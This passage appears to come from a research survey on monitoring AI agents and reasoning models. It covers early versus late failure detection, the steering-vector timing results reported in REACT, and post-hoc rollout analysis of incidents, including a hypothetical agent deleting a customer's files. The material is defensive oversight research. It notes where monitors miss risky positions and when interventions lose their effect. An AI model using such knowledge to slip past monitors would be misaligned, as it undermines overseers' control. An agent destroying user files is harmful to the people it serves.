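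Other results favour waiting until a run ends. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), measures of a model's uncertainty barely predicted failure midway through long tasks, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Successful and failed runs became distinguishable near the end, and retrying after a completed run worked better than intervening during it. This is the second situation in the value table. If nothing irreversible happens before the end, an accurate late signal can be more useful than an inaccurate early one.

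False stops can also discard good work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites an analysis in which 54.9% of failed programming runs stayed structurally close to a successful approach. Its system therefore keeps the agent's edits when it restarts a run. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, this reduced token use by 15–20% while stopping 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The detector was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should help it learn more than how hard a task is.

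The choice of label also matters. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains its detector to separate prefixes before an agent's first uncorrected critical error from those after it, so that sound early steps don't count as failures. Like other labels that depend on hindsight, this one can only be predicted during the run, so the detector's score is a probability.

### When an intervention still works

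An alarm also has to come while the planned intervention still works. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how the effect of one small intervention depends on its timing. They added a fixed vector to the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B at a single token near the start of its reasoning, then let the model write the rest freely. They measured the share of 273 harmful requests for which both the reasoning and the answer were safe.

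Applying the same vector at the same strength raised this share by 55 percentage points at the second token, 49 at the third and 27 at the fifth, but by only 8 to 12 points from the seventh to the ninth. Meanwhile, the AUROC of a risk probe rose from 0.65 at the prompt to 0.71 at the third token and 0.75 at the fifth. Waiting until the probe is most accurate would therefore mean intervening after much of the effect had gone.

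Most of the effect came through one word. The model usually opened its reasoning with "Okay, so I'm", and the edit at "so" changed the next word from "I" to "the" in 94% of evaluable pairs. Changing that word without editing the activations produced a gain of 49.6 points, compared with 50.7 for the full edit. Editing the activations but keeping the original word produced no gain.

This is the effect of a chosen replacement, which is different from influence. If the model writes "I" almost every time, an influence detector would not flag that position, even though it may be the best place to intervene.

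The early window may not generalize. When the reasoning was made to start with a neutral phrase such as "First,", the largest effect moved to the fourth token after the phrase, so its position depends on how the reasoning opens. In a single run with Qwen3-8B, which was already safe about 80% of the time, the edit raised that rate by 6 points at the first token and lowered it by 5 at the fifth. Early timing also doesn't matter for every intervention, since stopping a response works at any time before the deadline.

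Much of the benefit did not require monitoring the reasoning. An edit at the end of the prompt raised the share of safe outputs from 29% to 71%. The full method, which edits the third token if a simple classifier flags the request as harmful, raised it to 82%. The classifier is still useful because editing every response raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 5.3% to 10.7%, while editing only the flagged ones left it at 5.4%.

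### What has to wait until the output is finished

Stopping an output doesn't explain why the model produced it. After an incident, an investigator needs that explanation, and a developer needs to know whether the model will do the same thing again. Both have time for hours of rollouts, and both have the finished text, which is needed to answer some of the most useful questions.

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files. If rollouts from the original instructions show that it does so in 90% of attempts, the fault lies in the instructions or the model's training, and no single sentence of the reasoning explains it. If the deletion rate is 2% at the start and jumps to 70% at sentence 30, the investigator can examine that sentence. Attention suppression could show which earlier text it drew on, and a search of other logs could show how often the model has written something similar.

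Later analysis is also the only way to check a live detector that stops outputs. Once the monitor stops a response, nobody can tell from the logs how it would have ended, or whether the alarm was false. Rollouts from the stopped prefix show how the response might have ended. For a trace like those in *Thought Anchors*, 100 rollouts from the halfway point take about 210,000 tokens, which is practical for a sample of alarms.
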